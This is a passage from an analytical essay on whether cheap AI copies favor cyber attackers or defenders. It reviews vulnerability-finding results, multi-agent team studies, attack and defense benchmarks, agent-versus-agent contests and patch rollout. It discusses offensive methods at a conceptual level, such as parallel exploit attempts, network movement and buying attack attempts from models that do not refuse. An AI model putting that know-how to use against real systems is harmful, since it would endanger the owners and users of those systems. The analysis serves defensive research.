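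Publishing a patch can also make matters worse for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack people who have not installed the update. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* therefore expects AI search to favor defense eventually but predicts a difficult period in 2026 and 2027. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model can't show such a period because it has only one round. They suspect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but say they have not explored this in depth.

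### New code brings new flaws

The number of flaws in the model is fixed, but programmers add new flaws to real software as they change it. If they add 12 flaws a month and defenders remove 10, the number of open flaws grows by two a month and defenders never reach saturation. If defenders remove 20, they can work through the old flaws and then keep up with the new ones. ISRG's *Vulns and LLMs* (2026) points out that any change can introduce a vulnerability, including a change meant to fix one. AI could speed up both the removal and the introduction of flaws, since the same copies that search code can also write more of it.

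Defenders can improve their position by searching new code for vulnerabilities before they release it. ISRG recommends using AI to review every change, and *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that the advantage for defense will grow as this becomes normal. But reviewing new code would not protect old programs whose maintainers have stopped working on them, and ISRG warns that the vast majority of projects without the money or will to search their existing code will become extremely vulnerable.

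### Is AI search running out of flaws?

If defenders were close to saturation, a better search of the same program should find few new flaws. The best-known test so far used the Firefox browser, and *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures from its maker, Mozilla. A search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

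The first search had clearly come nowhere near finding all the bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the bugs as latent, meaning they were already in the code, so two releases' worth of new programming can't explain the jump. The totals don't show how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from a more thorough search. In either case, a defender who has found everything today's model can find may be far from saturation when a better one arrives. If attackers had run Mythos on Firefox first, they could have found as many as 271 flaws that Mozilla didn't know about.

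Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says the defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla reported that Mythos had found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. That would be encouraging if human experts could in principle recognize nearly every flaw, but it could also just mean that Mythos had not yet gone beyond what people can recognize.

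The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows no sign of running out of vulnerabilities either. In a talk reported by WeLiveSecurity (2026), the blog of the security company ESET, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University compared his team's searches of the kernel with a newspaper report that Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities there. Using earlier GPT models, his team found around 300, then about 600 after adding workflows like those used with Mythos, and approximately 1,000 after also training the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. The team could not write up its discoveries as fast as it made them, so these totals are weaker evidence than a count of flaws confirmed by the kernel's maintainers.

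The number of fixes was also still rising in July 2026. Microsoft's monthly updates covered 118 vulnerabilities in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, although only 208 of the June total were direct Microsoft vulnerabilities. The increase doesn't prove that the supply of vulnerabilities is large, because discoveries from a small supply would also rise before they declined.

Estimates of how many vulnerabilities remain are mostly educated guesses. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* suggests that Mythos, together with earlier tools, probably found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs it examined. Its reasons are that nobody had searched most of this code with AI before, and that severe flaws are often easy to recognize once somebody reads the right lines. It makes exceptions for some kinds of flaws, including errors that depend on the exact timing of events and weaknesses in cryptographic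 protocols. ISRG suggests that well-resourced projects might remove as much as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, though it puts a question mark after the figure.

The gap between these guesses matters a lot. If there are 100 flaws and both sides search independently with equal effort, the model gives about 19 zero-days when each side has found 75% of the flaws, which is still three quarters of the peak, and fewer than five when each has found 95%.

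Gaynor writes in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that the number of vulnerabilities in a program is one of the hardest questions for a security engineer to answer. The overlap between two searches would be better evidence of that number than either search's total. Suppose one search finds 60 flaws and an independent search finds 50, with 30 in common. The second search found half of the first one's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 100. WeLiveSecurity doesn't report the overlap for the Linux searches. Even if it did, two similar AI models would tend to miss the same flaws, so the estimate of how many remain would be too low.

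ISRG knows of a small number of projects in which AI finds few flaws. It attributes this to their choice of technology, testing, formal checks and limited scope, and it urges other projects to move to programming languages, such as Rust, that rule out whole classes of error. Such a project starts closer to saturation because it has fewer flaws, so its defenders need much less labor to find and fix them.

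## The case that the answer depends on the task and not on the side

The case for attack compares writing exploits, which splits into separate attempts, with installing fixes, which runs into delays. The case for defense compares two searches of the same code. A third view is that attackers and defenders each have some work that splits easily among copies and some that doesn't, so neither comparison settles which side gains more.

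Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), comes close to this view in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He points out that attackers and defenders do very different jobs once an intrusion is under way. Hiding a foothold inside a running program has little in common with recognizing that program and stopping it, so an AI could improve much more at one than at the other. He expects researchers will have to judge such effects "on a task-by-task basis". The most detailed evidence on how much tasks differ comes from outside security.

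### One agent or several

The study in which Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams covers, in its 2026 revision, 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. The five arrangements are:

- Single: one agent does everything in sequence and keeps the full record of its work.
- Independent: several agents work alone, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
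- Centralized: a coordinator hands out parts of the job, checks the results and combines them.
- Decentralized: the agents discuss the job in rounds until they agree.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the work, but the agents can also message one another.

Teams usually had three working agents, plus a coordinator in some arrangements. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable was GPT-5. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total compute, so each agent in a team had less compute than an agent working alone.

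The table gives the single agent's average score on each set of tasks and how far above or below it two kinds of team scored.

| Tasks | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
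| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralized teams did best on web research, where they outperformed the single agent by 9.2%, and on office work, where they outperformed it by 5.6%. Across all tasks and arrangements, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but individual results included very large gains and losses.

The agents' records help explain the extremes. For a question about a merger, the coordinator could give one agent the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations. A single agent had to work through these in turn and covered less. In Minecraft, one agent can make a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting, though only the crafting needed an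 agent. Messages between the agents used up tokens that the team needed for the task.

Kim and colleagues rate the financial and Minecraft tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the opposite results to whether a task's steps depend on one another. The ratings partly reflect how teams performed, so they are not independent evidence for that explanation, and the records of the agents' work are better evidence.

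### The cost of working together

A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, each a round of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 11.4, decentralized teams 26.1, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages, where n is the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The exponent is above 1, so the number of turns grows faster than the team size. The formula predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, though its data come from teams of at most four. The researchers conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. In their separate test of teams of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, which suggests that the limit varies.

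These costs apply only to agents that collaborate on one job, and not to copies that work on unrelated targets or programs.

Based on the agents' records, mistakes spread an estimated 17.2 times as much in independent teams as in a single agent, but only 4.4 times as much in centralized teams, where a coordinator could catch them. The difference in failure rates was much smaller. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The estimated spread of mistakes also did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included the other drawbacks of coordination.

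Teams helped less when a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent's success rate exceeded about 45%, and they call this their most robust finding. But the result linking this pattern to the number of agents was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Three newer models fit the pattern on web research. The best team raised the score of GPT-5.2, which started at 45%, by only 6.7%, while two Gemini 3.0 models that started at 34% and 36% gained about 40%. If the pattern holds more widely, teams will help less on any given task as models improve.

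### How far this carries over to security

None of the six benchmarks is a security benchmark. The command-line set includes some security tasks, but the researchers used only 20 of its tasks in all. Their statistical model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back to test it, but they acknowledge that it does not predict success rates well on new kinds of task.

The study also compares ways to divide a fixed amount of compute, whereas someone who adds copies usually adds compute too. But extra compute does not always make a team better than a single agent. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute of a single agent got the same score, 0.739.

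The poor results of independent teams are the least likely to carry over to attackers. The system in the study joined the agents' answers, including the bad ones. An attacker can test each exploit and ignore the failures, so separate attempts may be a better use of copies than a team. In *PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, teams did better than simply sampling several answers in only 24% of 360 comparisons.

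How well a job can be split among agents also depends on the model doing it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that an agent that receives a summary can't know more about the original material than an agent that read all of it. With equal compute, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that required combining several facts. But Tran and Kiela's argument depends on the single agent making perfect use of everything it has read. They expect teams to become competitive when it doesn't, or when the teams can use more compute.

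*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) measures how much an agent's performance declines as a job goes on, and how much a team's performance drops each time one agent hands the job to another. It uses these measurements to predict how long a job must be before handing it over every five steps works better than leaving it with one agent. A long intrusion or investigation might exceed that length even though its steps have to happen in order. Several agents would then make success more likely without finishing the job any sooner.

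Some evidence from security supports this. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) used 30 exercises in which an agent had to break into a practice system. Single agents often took sensible-looking steps without an overall plan, while teams with a planner worked more systematically. That is a reason to add one planner, and perhaps a few specialists, but we can infer little from it about the value of adding a thousand more copies.

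### Tasks by how well they split

The table applies three questions to the main tasks on each side. "Inference" in the last column means that the row is based on how the task works, not on a measurement of how AI copies divide the work.

| Task | Side | Can copies work alone? | Can a program check success? | What forces an order? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching code for flaws | Both | Yes, on different programs or files | Often, if the flaw causes a crash or allows an exploit | Very little | Large numbers of finds measured; how well it splits is inference |
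| Writing an exploit for a known flaw | Attack, and defenders testing their own code | Yes, as separate attempts | Yes, in most cases | Steps within each attempt | Separate attempts and automatic checks measured on one small program |
| Scanning many machines for weaknesses | Both | Yes, on different machines | Partly, because some reports are false | Very little | Measured on one university network |
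| Moving through an unknown network | Attack | Only to a small extent within one network | Partly: access is easy to confirm, but stealth is not | Each machine reveals where to go next | Inference |
| Applying standard security settings | Defense | Yes, on different machines | Mostly, though a correct setting can still disrupt work | Some settings depend on others | Inference |
| Sorting alerts | Defense | Mostly, until several alerts turn out to belong together | Rarely | Linking alerts comes after reading them | Inference |
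| Reconstructing an incident | Defense | For reading logs, but less so for explaining them | No, because nobody has the right answer to compare | Each finding shows where to look next | Inference |
| Repairing one flaw | Defense | Only in part | Partly, through tests | The fix must exist before testing and installation | Inference |

Anthropic says it used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, in every major operating system and web browser. That much separate code is easy to divide among copies, but the total doesn't show how the number of finds changed as copies were added. The exploit row relies on Heelan's QuickJS experiment. For scanning, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. It found that the agents had advantages in systematic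 scanning and in attacking several targets at once, but made more false reports than human professionals.

Movement through a network is harder to divide among copies because an attacker can't plan the whole route from outside. A password found on the first machine may open the second, which may hold a list of the others. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) stresses that agents must keep to a coherent strategy over many steps and decide when to abandon one path for another. Copies can try different routes from the same machine, but they can't explore the third machine before one of them reaches it.

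Defenders face a similar problem when they work out what an intruder did. A hundred copies can read the logs of a hundred machines at once, but a login that looks ordinary in one log may matter only because of a file transfer in another. A copy that has read just the first log may leave the login out of its summary. Once investigators connect the two events, they know which machine to examine next.

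The table gives some support to the third view, but it does not show that attackers and defenders have equal amounts of each kind of work.

### Forty-four effects of AI

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attack, nine that it favors defense, and 48 claims about its general character. He then considered how AI might change each one and listed 44 possible effects. He calls the assessments preliminary and does not estimate the size of the effects. Some could go either way, such as "increase or decrease systemic vulnerabilities", so counting them would not show which side gains.

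Several of the effects involve the number of targets. Lohn notes that an attacker who only wants to cause havoc in a town can make up for slow progress against each target by hitting the police station, the dam, the electric grid and the fire department at the same time. AI may also help programmers produce more software, which would give attackers more targets and defenders more code to protect.

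Defenders have a lot of work that is tedious but not hard. The US government's main catalog of security controls runs to almost 500 pages, and small organizations rarely have the staff to follow it. Copies of an AI could apply the controls and investigate more alerts, which would let defenders use more sensitive alarms. When one defender recognizes a new attack, automated updates can also pass the information to many others, so their copies don't have to discover it again.

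Coordination causes trouble on both sides. A defender may need permission to buy a tool, disconnect a service or wipe a machine. Where waiting for permission is the slowest step, Lohn expects faster AI to benefit attackers more. Defenders can run large models on their own computers and give them all the data they need, but an attacker inside someone else's network has to use a small model on the victim's machines or exchange data with a larger one outside, and either can alert the defender. An attacker with a million copies in its own data center can therefore use them all to search public code but can't bring them all into the intrusion.

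Defenders can also add serial steps to the attacker's job. They can lock an account after several wrong passwords, or require a person to approve a large file transfer. An intrusion with two hours of serial work and eight hours of work that copies can share would take a hundred copies about 2.1 hours. If the defender adds six one-hour pauses that the attacker can't avoid, the job takes about 8.1 hours, and no number of copies can bring it below eight. The pauses inconvenience the defender's own staff, which limits how many an organization will accept.

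In its summary of the collection, CSET says such delays could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, if AI performs the defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with newly discovered flaws and attack methods. CSET considers that outcome far from guaranteed.

### A contest still has a winner

One objection to the task-level view is that an organization cares whether an intruder gets its data, and a list of which tasks can be split among copies can't answer that. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that the advantage will vary from tool to tool but still treats the net advantage as something people can measure and influence. The task-level view is compatible with this, but it implies that finding the net advantage means adding up the tasks, which takes more than knowing how well each one splits.

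Forecasters would first have to choose an outcome. Lohn lists several meanings of the balance between attack and defense, including money spent, damage done and the power to coerce, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. A narrower outcome would be enough for a single forecast, such as whether a thief copies a company's customer records within a month.

The answer also depends on how much of each task each side has to do. CNAS argues that as the best AI needs more compute, defenders may be unable to afford it for all their systems, while attackers can still afford it for the few they choose. If a thorough search costs $100 per system, a company with 5,000 systems pays $500,000 to search them all, and an attacker who picks 50 pays $5,000. Both can split the search among copies equally well, but the side still matters because it determines how much searching there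 is to do.

The order of the tasks also matters, so totaling the time that copies save is not enough. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs ten days to find a way into a network and four more to reach the data. The defender needs six days after the break-in to notice it and two more to trace and shut out the intruder. The attacker gets the data on day 14, four days before the defender would have finished.

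Now suppose both sides run enough copies that the attacker finds a way in ten times as fast and the defender notices the break-in ten times as fast, while the other steps take as long as before. The attacker enters after one day and would reach the data on day 5. The defender notices 0.6 days after the break-in and shuts the attacker out on day 3.6. The defender now wins, even though copies saved the attacker nine days and the defender only 5.4, because time saved before the break-in doesn't help the attacker reach the data before being shut out. If copies could also make movement through the network ten times as fast, the attacker would have the data by day 1.4 and win again.

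The mix of tasks can change as copies become cheaper. Attackers can look for attacks that avoid serial work, which copies can't share. Lohn gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private information on web servers without first moving through a network. Defenders can respond by taking a risky service offline or redesigning it so that one flaw exposes less. A forecast based on today's intrusions would therefore probably overstate how much serial work attackers will face, unless defenders also redesign their systems.

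## What tests show about returns to extra compute on each side

The three views predict different effects from extra compute, so measurements could help to choose between them. Researchers have measured attack and defense at several budgets, but nearly always by giving each agent more compute per run, so most results are better evidence about longer attempts than about more copies.

### One budget for attack and defense

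The closest comparison so far is *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026). It tested the same models on attack and defense tasks, used the same software for both, and capped spending on each attempt.

The attack tasks were the 39 challenges of Cybench, a public set of exercises from hacking competitions. In each, an agent has to get past the protections of a small isolated system and recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents could run commands and Python code, and had three chances to submit an answer.

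The defense tasks were 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. The questions come from a public competition run by Splunk, whose software lets security staff search their logs. The agents searched the company's logs and could look up outside information, such as who had registered a web address. After a wrong answer, the agent saw a hint, and a correct answer then earned fewer points.

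The cap was $2.10 per attempt in most runs, and each model tried every task three times. To estimate the scores under a smaller budget, the researchers rescored any attempt that had cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The agents had no information about their budgets, so they couldn't have worked differently to save money. The table shows the scores at the two budgets, with 95% intervals for the gains in percentage points.

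| Model | Attack score, $0.80 to full budget | Gain on attack | Defense score, $0.80 to full budget | Gain on defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% to 93.9% | 2.6 (0.0 to 7.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 74.1% to 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |
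| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% to 43.9% | 0.0 | 73.8% to 77.8% | 4.0 (0.0 to 9.6) |

Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash gained much more on attack, while GPT-5.5 gained more on defense. The zero for DeepSeek v4 Pro on attack is uninformative because that run had a $0.75 cap, so it produced no data above $0.80.

Kassianik and colleagues think the extra money usually let an agent on Cybench explore for longer and recover from false starts. DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges there after more than 800 tool calls (commands and other actions). In the log investigation, they think the extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had already missed the important field. The strongest models came close to their best defense scores within about 20 tool calls.

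The researchers also reran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the defense questions with its spending cap doubled to $4.20. Its score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%, a change they call inconclusive (interval −4.9 to +6.9 points). The agents hardly used the larger allowance. The run with the higher cap cost $39.29, less than the first run's $43.50, and the average attempt cost under 50 cents in both. Some attempts also hit a separate message limit. The test therefore doesn't show what the agent would have achieved by spending twice as much.

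### What the comparison leaves open

The comparison does not show what two or three agents would achieve with $0.80 each. The same records could give a first answer, since each model tried every task three times. Kassianik and colleagues averaged the three results, but an attacker needs only one success. Counting a challenge as solved if any of the three attempts solved it would show what two extra copies add. That count would be less meaningful for the defense questions, because a real investigator has no one to confirm which of three answers is right.

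Some scores also had little room to rise. Claude Opus 4.8 already had 91.3% of the defense points at $0.80, so it could gain at most 8.7 more. As a share of the points still missing before the extra spending, its gains were 42% on attack and 30% on defense, a much smaller gap than between the raw gains of 18.8 and 2.6 points. For GPT-5.5, the shares are about 30% on attack and 27% on defense, so its apparent advantage on defense nearly disappears. The difference remains large for DeepSeek v4 Flash, with 43% on attack and nothing on defense.

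The models had probably seen some of the defense answers in training. Splunk released the data in 2017, and given only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. Recalling a memorized answer takes almost no compute, so a model earns those points even at the smallest budget, which leaves fewer for a larger budget to add. Claude Fable 5 earned only 14.6% without tools and 88.4% with them, so a high score does not always depend on memorization. Kassianik and colleagues report no similar check for Cybench, which is also public.

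The format also made the test less sequential than a real investigation. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agents received facts from earlier questions that a real investigator would have to discover first. GPT-5.5 scored 89.7% on the questions that stood alone and 79.5% on those that depended on earlier ones, even with those facts provided. Without them, one early mistake could have led to several wrong answers later.

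Answering questions about past incidents is also only one part of defense. Agents in the test did not have to search code, write or install fixes, or stop an active intruder. Kassianik and colleagues present the defense result as a lesson about designing tests, not as a final claim about how useful agents are to security teams.

Refusals can lower a model's attack score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on Cybench because it refused 106 of 117 attempts. It scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though other things may also have changed between the runs. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused no attempts and scored 86.4%, so an attacker can buy useful attempts from a model that doesn't refuse.

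### Attacks with much larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute has tested attacks at budgets far above a few dollars. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from The Last Ones, a practice network in which an attack takes 32 steps. Five models each made five attempts of up to 100 million tokens and were scored on the share of steps they completed.

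Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because the remaining steps were beyond its ability. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off at a high average score, but below the full 32 steps. On a separate set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks similar to Cybench, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

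"Still improving" sets a low bar here. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the rate of improvement at the cap as

(score at the cap − score at half the cap)/log₁₀(2)

and count a model as still improving if this is at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a model passes if doubling its budget adds 0.3 points. The results show that the attack curves had not flattened completely, but a model could meet this standard while gaining very little from another 50 million tokens.

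The study had no matching defense test; the closest was SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair or extend ordinary software. Raising the budget there from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on average. Most failed attempts ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and few ran out of tokens, so a larger budget couldn't help much.

Letting the agent submit more than one answer helped considerably more, raising the average success rate on SWE-Bench Pro by 14.4 points. Nearly all of that gain came within the first four submissions. This suggests that someone writing fixes could benefit from a few attempts and a good test, but gain little from further attempts. However, the tasks were not security fixes, so the result is weak evidence that defense has lower returns than attack.

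### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also split a fixed token budget equally among one, two, five or ten attempts, which is closer to running many copies. They counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. With the largest budget, going from one attempt to ten raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Scores rose less on tasks where agents had to use tools, from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

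On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting a token budget across ten attempts worked better than spending it all on one only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or two to three million per attempt. With ten million tokens to spend on one repair, a single long attempt did better. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on TerminalBench with ten attempts than with one.

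The researchers left both sets of security tasks out of this analysis because they had collected that data separately, under slightly different conditions. We therefore don't know whether an attacker with 100 million tokens should use them on one run through The Last Ones or on ten shorter runs. The comparison also holds the total number of tokens fixed, so it doesn't show what ten copies would achieve if each had that many tokens.

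Competitions give some idea of how well copies do when they work on separate problems. In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in seven security contests, most of them designed for people. In one, several copies worked on different challenges at once, and together they solved 19 of 20 and roughly matched the fastest human team for the first 17 minutes. Anthropic suggests that one copy per challenge might have been faster.

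More time rarely helped Claude solve hard challenges. In a contest run by Airbnb, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and only two more over the next two days. In PlaidCTF, a much harder contest, it solved none despite many attempts. These results came from 2025 models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably.

### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

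The attack and defense tasks above involve different systems, so one set may be easier. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoided part of this problem by testing both sides on the same 40 vulnerabilities from 25 real software projects. Organizations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for each vulnerability. In three separate tasks per vulnerability, an agent had to find it without being told where it was, exploit it after being told about it, or patch it. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks of each type that each of five agents, out of eight tested, completed in up to three attempts.

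| Agent | Find | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The commercial coding agents Codex CLI and Claude Code were much better at patching than at exploiting. The custom agents that Zhang and colleagues built were about equally good at both. Moving the model o3-high from a custom agent to Codex CLI raised its exploit score by 10 points and its patch score by 55.

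Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents' tools for reading and editing code explain the gap. Budget may also have mattered, because the custom agents had to stop after 50 model calls and the commercial agents had no such limit. If the limit explains much of the gap, patching would gain more than exploiting from a larger budget per run, the reverse of Claude Opus 4.8's results on Cybench and Splunk. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that the software around a model can determine which side appears stronger.

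A patch passed if it blocked one supplied exploit and the program still passed its tests. A passing patch could have left another way to exploit the same flaw, or broken something the tests didn't cover. The scores also combine up to three attempts, so they don't show how much the second and third added.

*BountyBench* suggests one way to use many copies. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents what type of weakness to look for, the rewards for the flaws they found rose from $9,700 to $18,705 across all eight agents. Standard lists contain fewer than 1,000 types, so an operator who doesn't know the right one could assign a copy to each. Codex CLI with o3-high cost an estimated $2.44 per task with this hint, so 1,000 searches would cost about $2,400 per system at 2025 prices. Most of the copies would be looking for a weakness that isn't there, and might produce false reports. Both attackers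 and defenders could use this method.

### Agents attacking and defending at the same time

*Cybersecurity AI*, from October 2025, reports 23 matches between two teams of AI agents. In each match, the teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own while breaking into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful because attack and defense faced each other directly.

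Among the 46 team entries, attackers broke in 13 times (28.3%) and defenders patched at least one flaw 25 times (54.3%). If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time. But defenders often damaged their own services while making changes. They patched a flaw and kept everything running in only 11 cases (23.9%), and they also kept the intruder out in only seven of those (15.2% of all entries). Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

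That doesn't show that the sides were equal. The attackers' lead over defenders who kept their services running was 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from −13.6 to +22.3, so the data are consistent with a considerable advantage for either side. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes the result as "an equilibrium", and a later version of *Cybersecurity AI* claims that it decisively challenges the idea of an attacker advantage. Those conclusions are too strong for 23 matches, 12 of which were draws.

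The patching rate also overstates how much protection the patches gave. In the match-by-match results, attackers entered eight of the 25 machines where defenders patched at least one flaw and five of the 21 where they patched none. The records don't show whether each patch came before the break-in, and machines with obvious flaws may have been easier both to patch and to break into. Still, these numbers give no sign that patching at least one flaw kept attackers out.

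In the contests, defenders began with full administrative access to their machines, while attackers knew only an address. The short matches left attackers little time for multi-step intrusions, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Alias Robotics makes the agent software used in the contests and would benefit if defenders followed the paper's recommendation to adopt it.

*Certifying Ghosts* reports better results for defenders in later tests, in which agents strengthened systems, watched them and responded to attacks in real time. These agents reduced attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. A model small enough for a company to run on its own machines did as well as a leading one. Those results suggest that defenders don't always need the most expensive model, but they don't show how much a second or tenth defending agent would add.

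In two of Anthropic's 2025 competitions, Claude defended a live network against human attackers. It placed 10th of 28 teams in an eight-hour qualifier, where the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they did the human teams, and 6th of 9 in the two-day regional contest. Claude had trouble with the length of the work. One server displayed an animated aquarium at login, which filled Claude's working memory. The system then passed a summary to a new instance, which lost track of the attempt to log in. A better way to carry information forward would have helped more here than extra copies with the same problem.

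Incidents outside competitions don't provide a cleaner comparison. A swarm of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face said that the swarm took many thousands of actions, and that AI help with the logs let it reconstruct events in hours instead of the days it would have expected. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that there was no comparable investigation at human speed, and that researchers have no common measure of the pace of attack and defense. The incident shows that both sides can use AI to work quickly, but not which gained more.

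### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the number of copies on matched attack and defense tasks. Kim and colleagues' study of agent teams varied the number of agents, but on general tasks and with total compute fixed. A direct test would give both sides the same model, keep each copy's run budget fixed, and compare 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies.

The attack and defense tasks would need to involve the same systems. Researchers could build several dozen small company networks that no model had seen in training, each with a known set of flaws and a file for the attacker to steal. Attackers would have to find a way in and reach the file. Defenders would have to find the flaws, install fixes without interrupting the service, and remove any intruder. Researchers could then measure both sides' success by the chance that the attacker copies the file within a fixed time.

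Each side's number of copies would have to vary separately. The figures in this table are invented, and show the attacker's chance of success.

| | 1 defending copy | 100 defending copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attacking copy | 30% | 10% |
| 100 attacking copies | 80% | 45% |

With these numbers, giving the attacker 99 extra copies would raise its chance of success by 50 points against a defender with one copy, while giving the defender 99 extra copies would lower that chance by 20 points against an attacker with one. If cheaper AI let both sides go from one copy to 100, the chance would rise from 30% to 45%, so attackers would gain overall. A real experiment might also show that the side that benefits changes between ten copies and 1,000, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts for the search for flaws.

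Researchers would have to repeat the test with several limits on how long each copy can run, because 100 copies that each stop too early may achieve less than one that keeps going. They should also test copies that work separately and copies that divide a job and share what they learn.

The test would also need realistic delays on both sides, such as the wait to install a fix and the account locks that slow an attacker. Researchers could run the contest with and without these delays to see how much they affect the result.

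Model fees alone shouldn't prevent a simpler version. GPT-5.5 cost about 36 cents per attempt on Cybench, so 1,000 attempts at each of the 39 challenges would cost roughly $14,000. If the attempts are separate, researchers can draw random groups of ten or 100 from those results to estimate how well fewer copies would do. Defense questions would cost a similar amount, at about 31 cents per attempt with Claude Opus 4.8. However, researchers would need a rule for choosing among 1,000 answers without the answer key.

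## How much of fixing can be done side by side

A fix protects a machine only once it is running there. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge certificates. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library now has a patch, but each device stays exposed until its maker adopts the new version and the device installs it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does not include the work of adopting and installing patches.

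### From a report to a protected machine

The table follows one flaw in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The third column lists the work AI copies could take over, whether or not organizations allow it today.

| Step | Who has to act | What copies can do | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the report | The finder, an outside security firm or the maintainers | Reproduce the flaw, compare it with earlier reports, draft the write-up | The maintainers' judgment of whether it matters |
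| Writing the fix | The maintainers | Trace the cause and try many candidate fixes | The choice between fixes that change how the program behaves |
| Testing | The maintainers | Run separate tests on separate machines | Each build, and any test that has to run for days |
| Releasing | The maintainers, then everyone who repackages the software | Prepare packages and adapt the fix to older versions | Approval and a release date |
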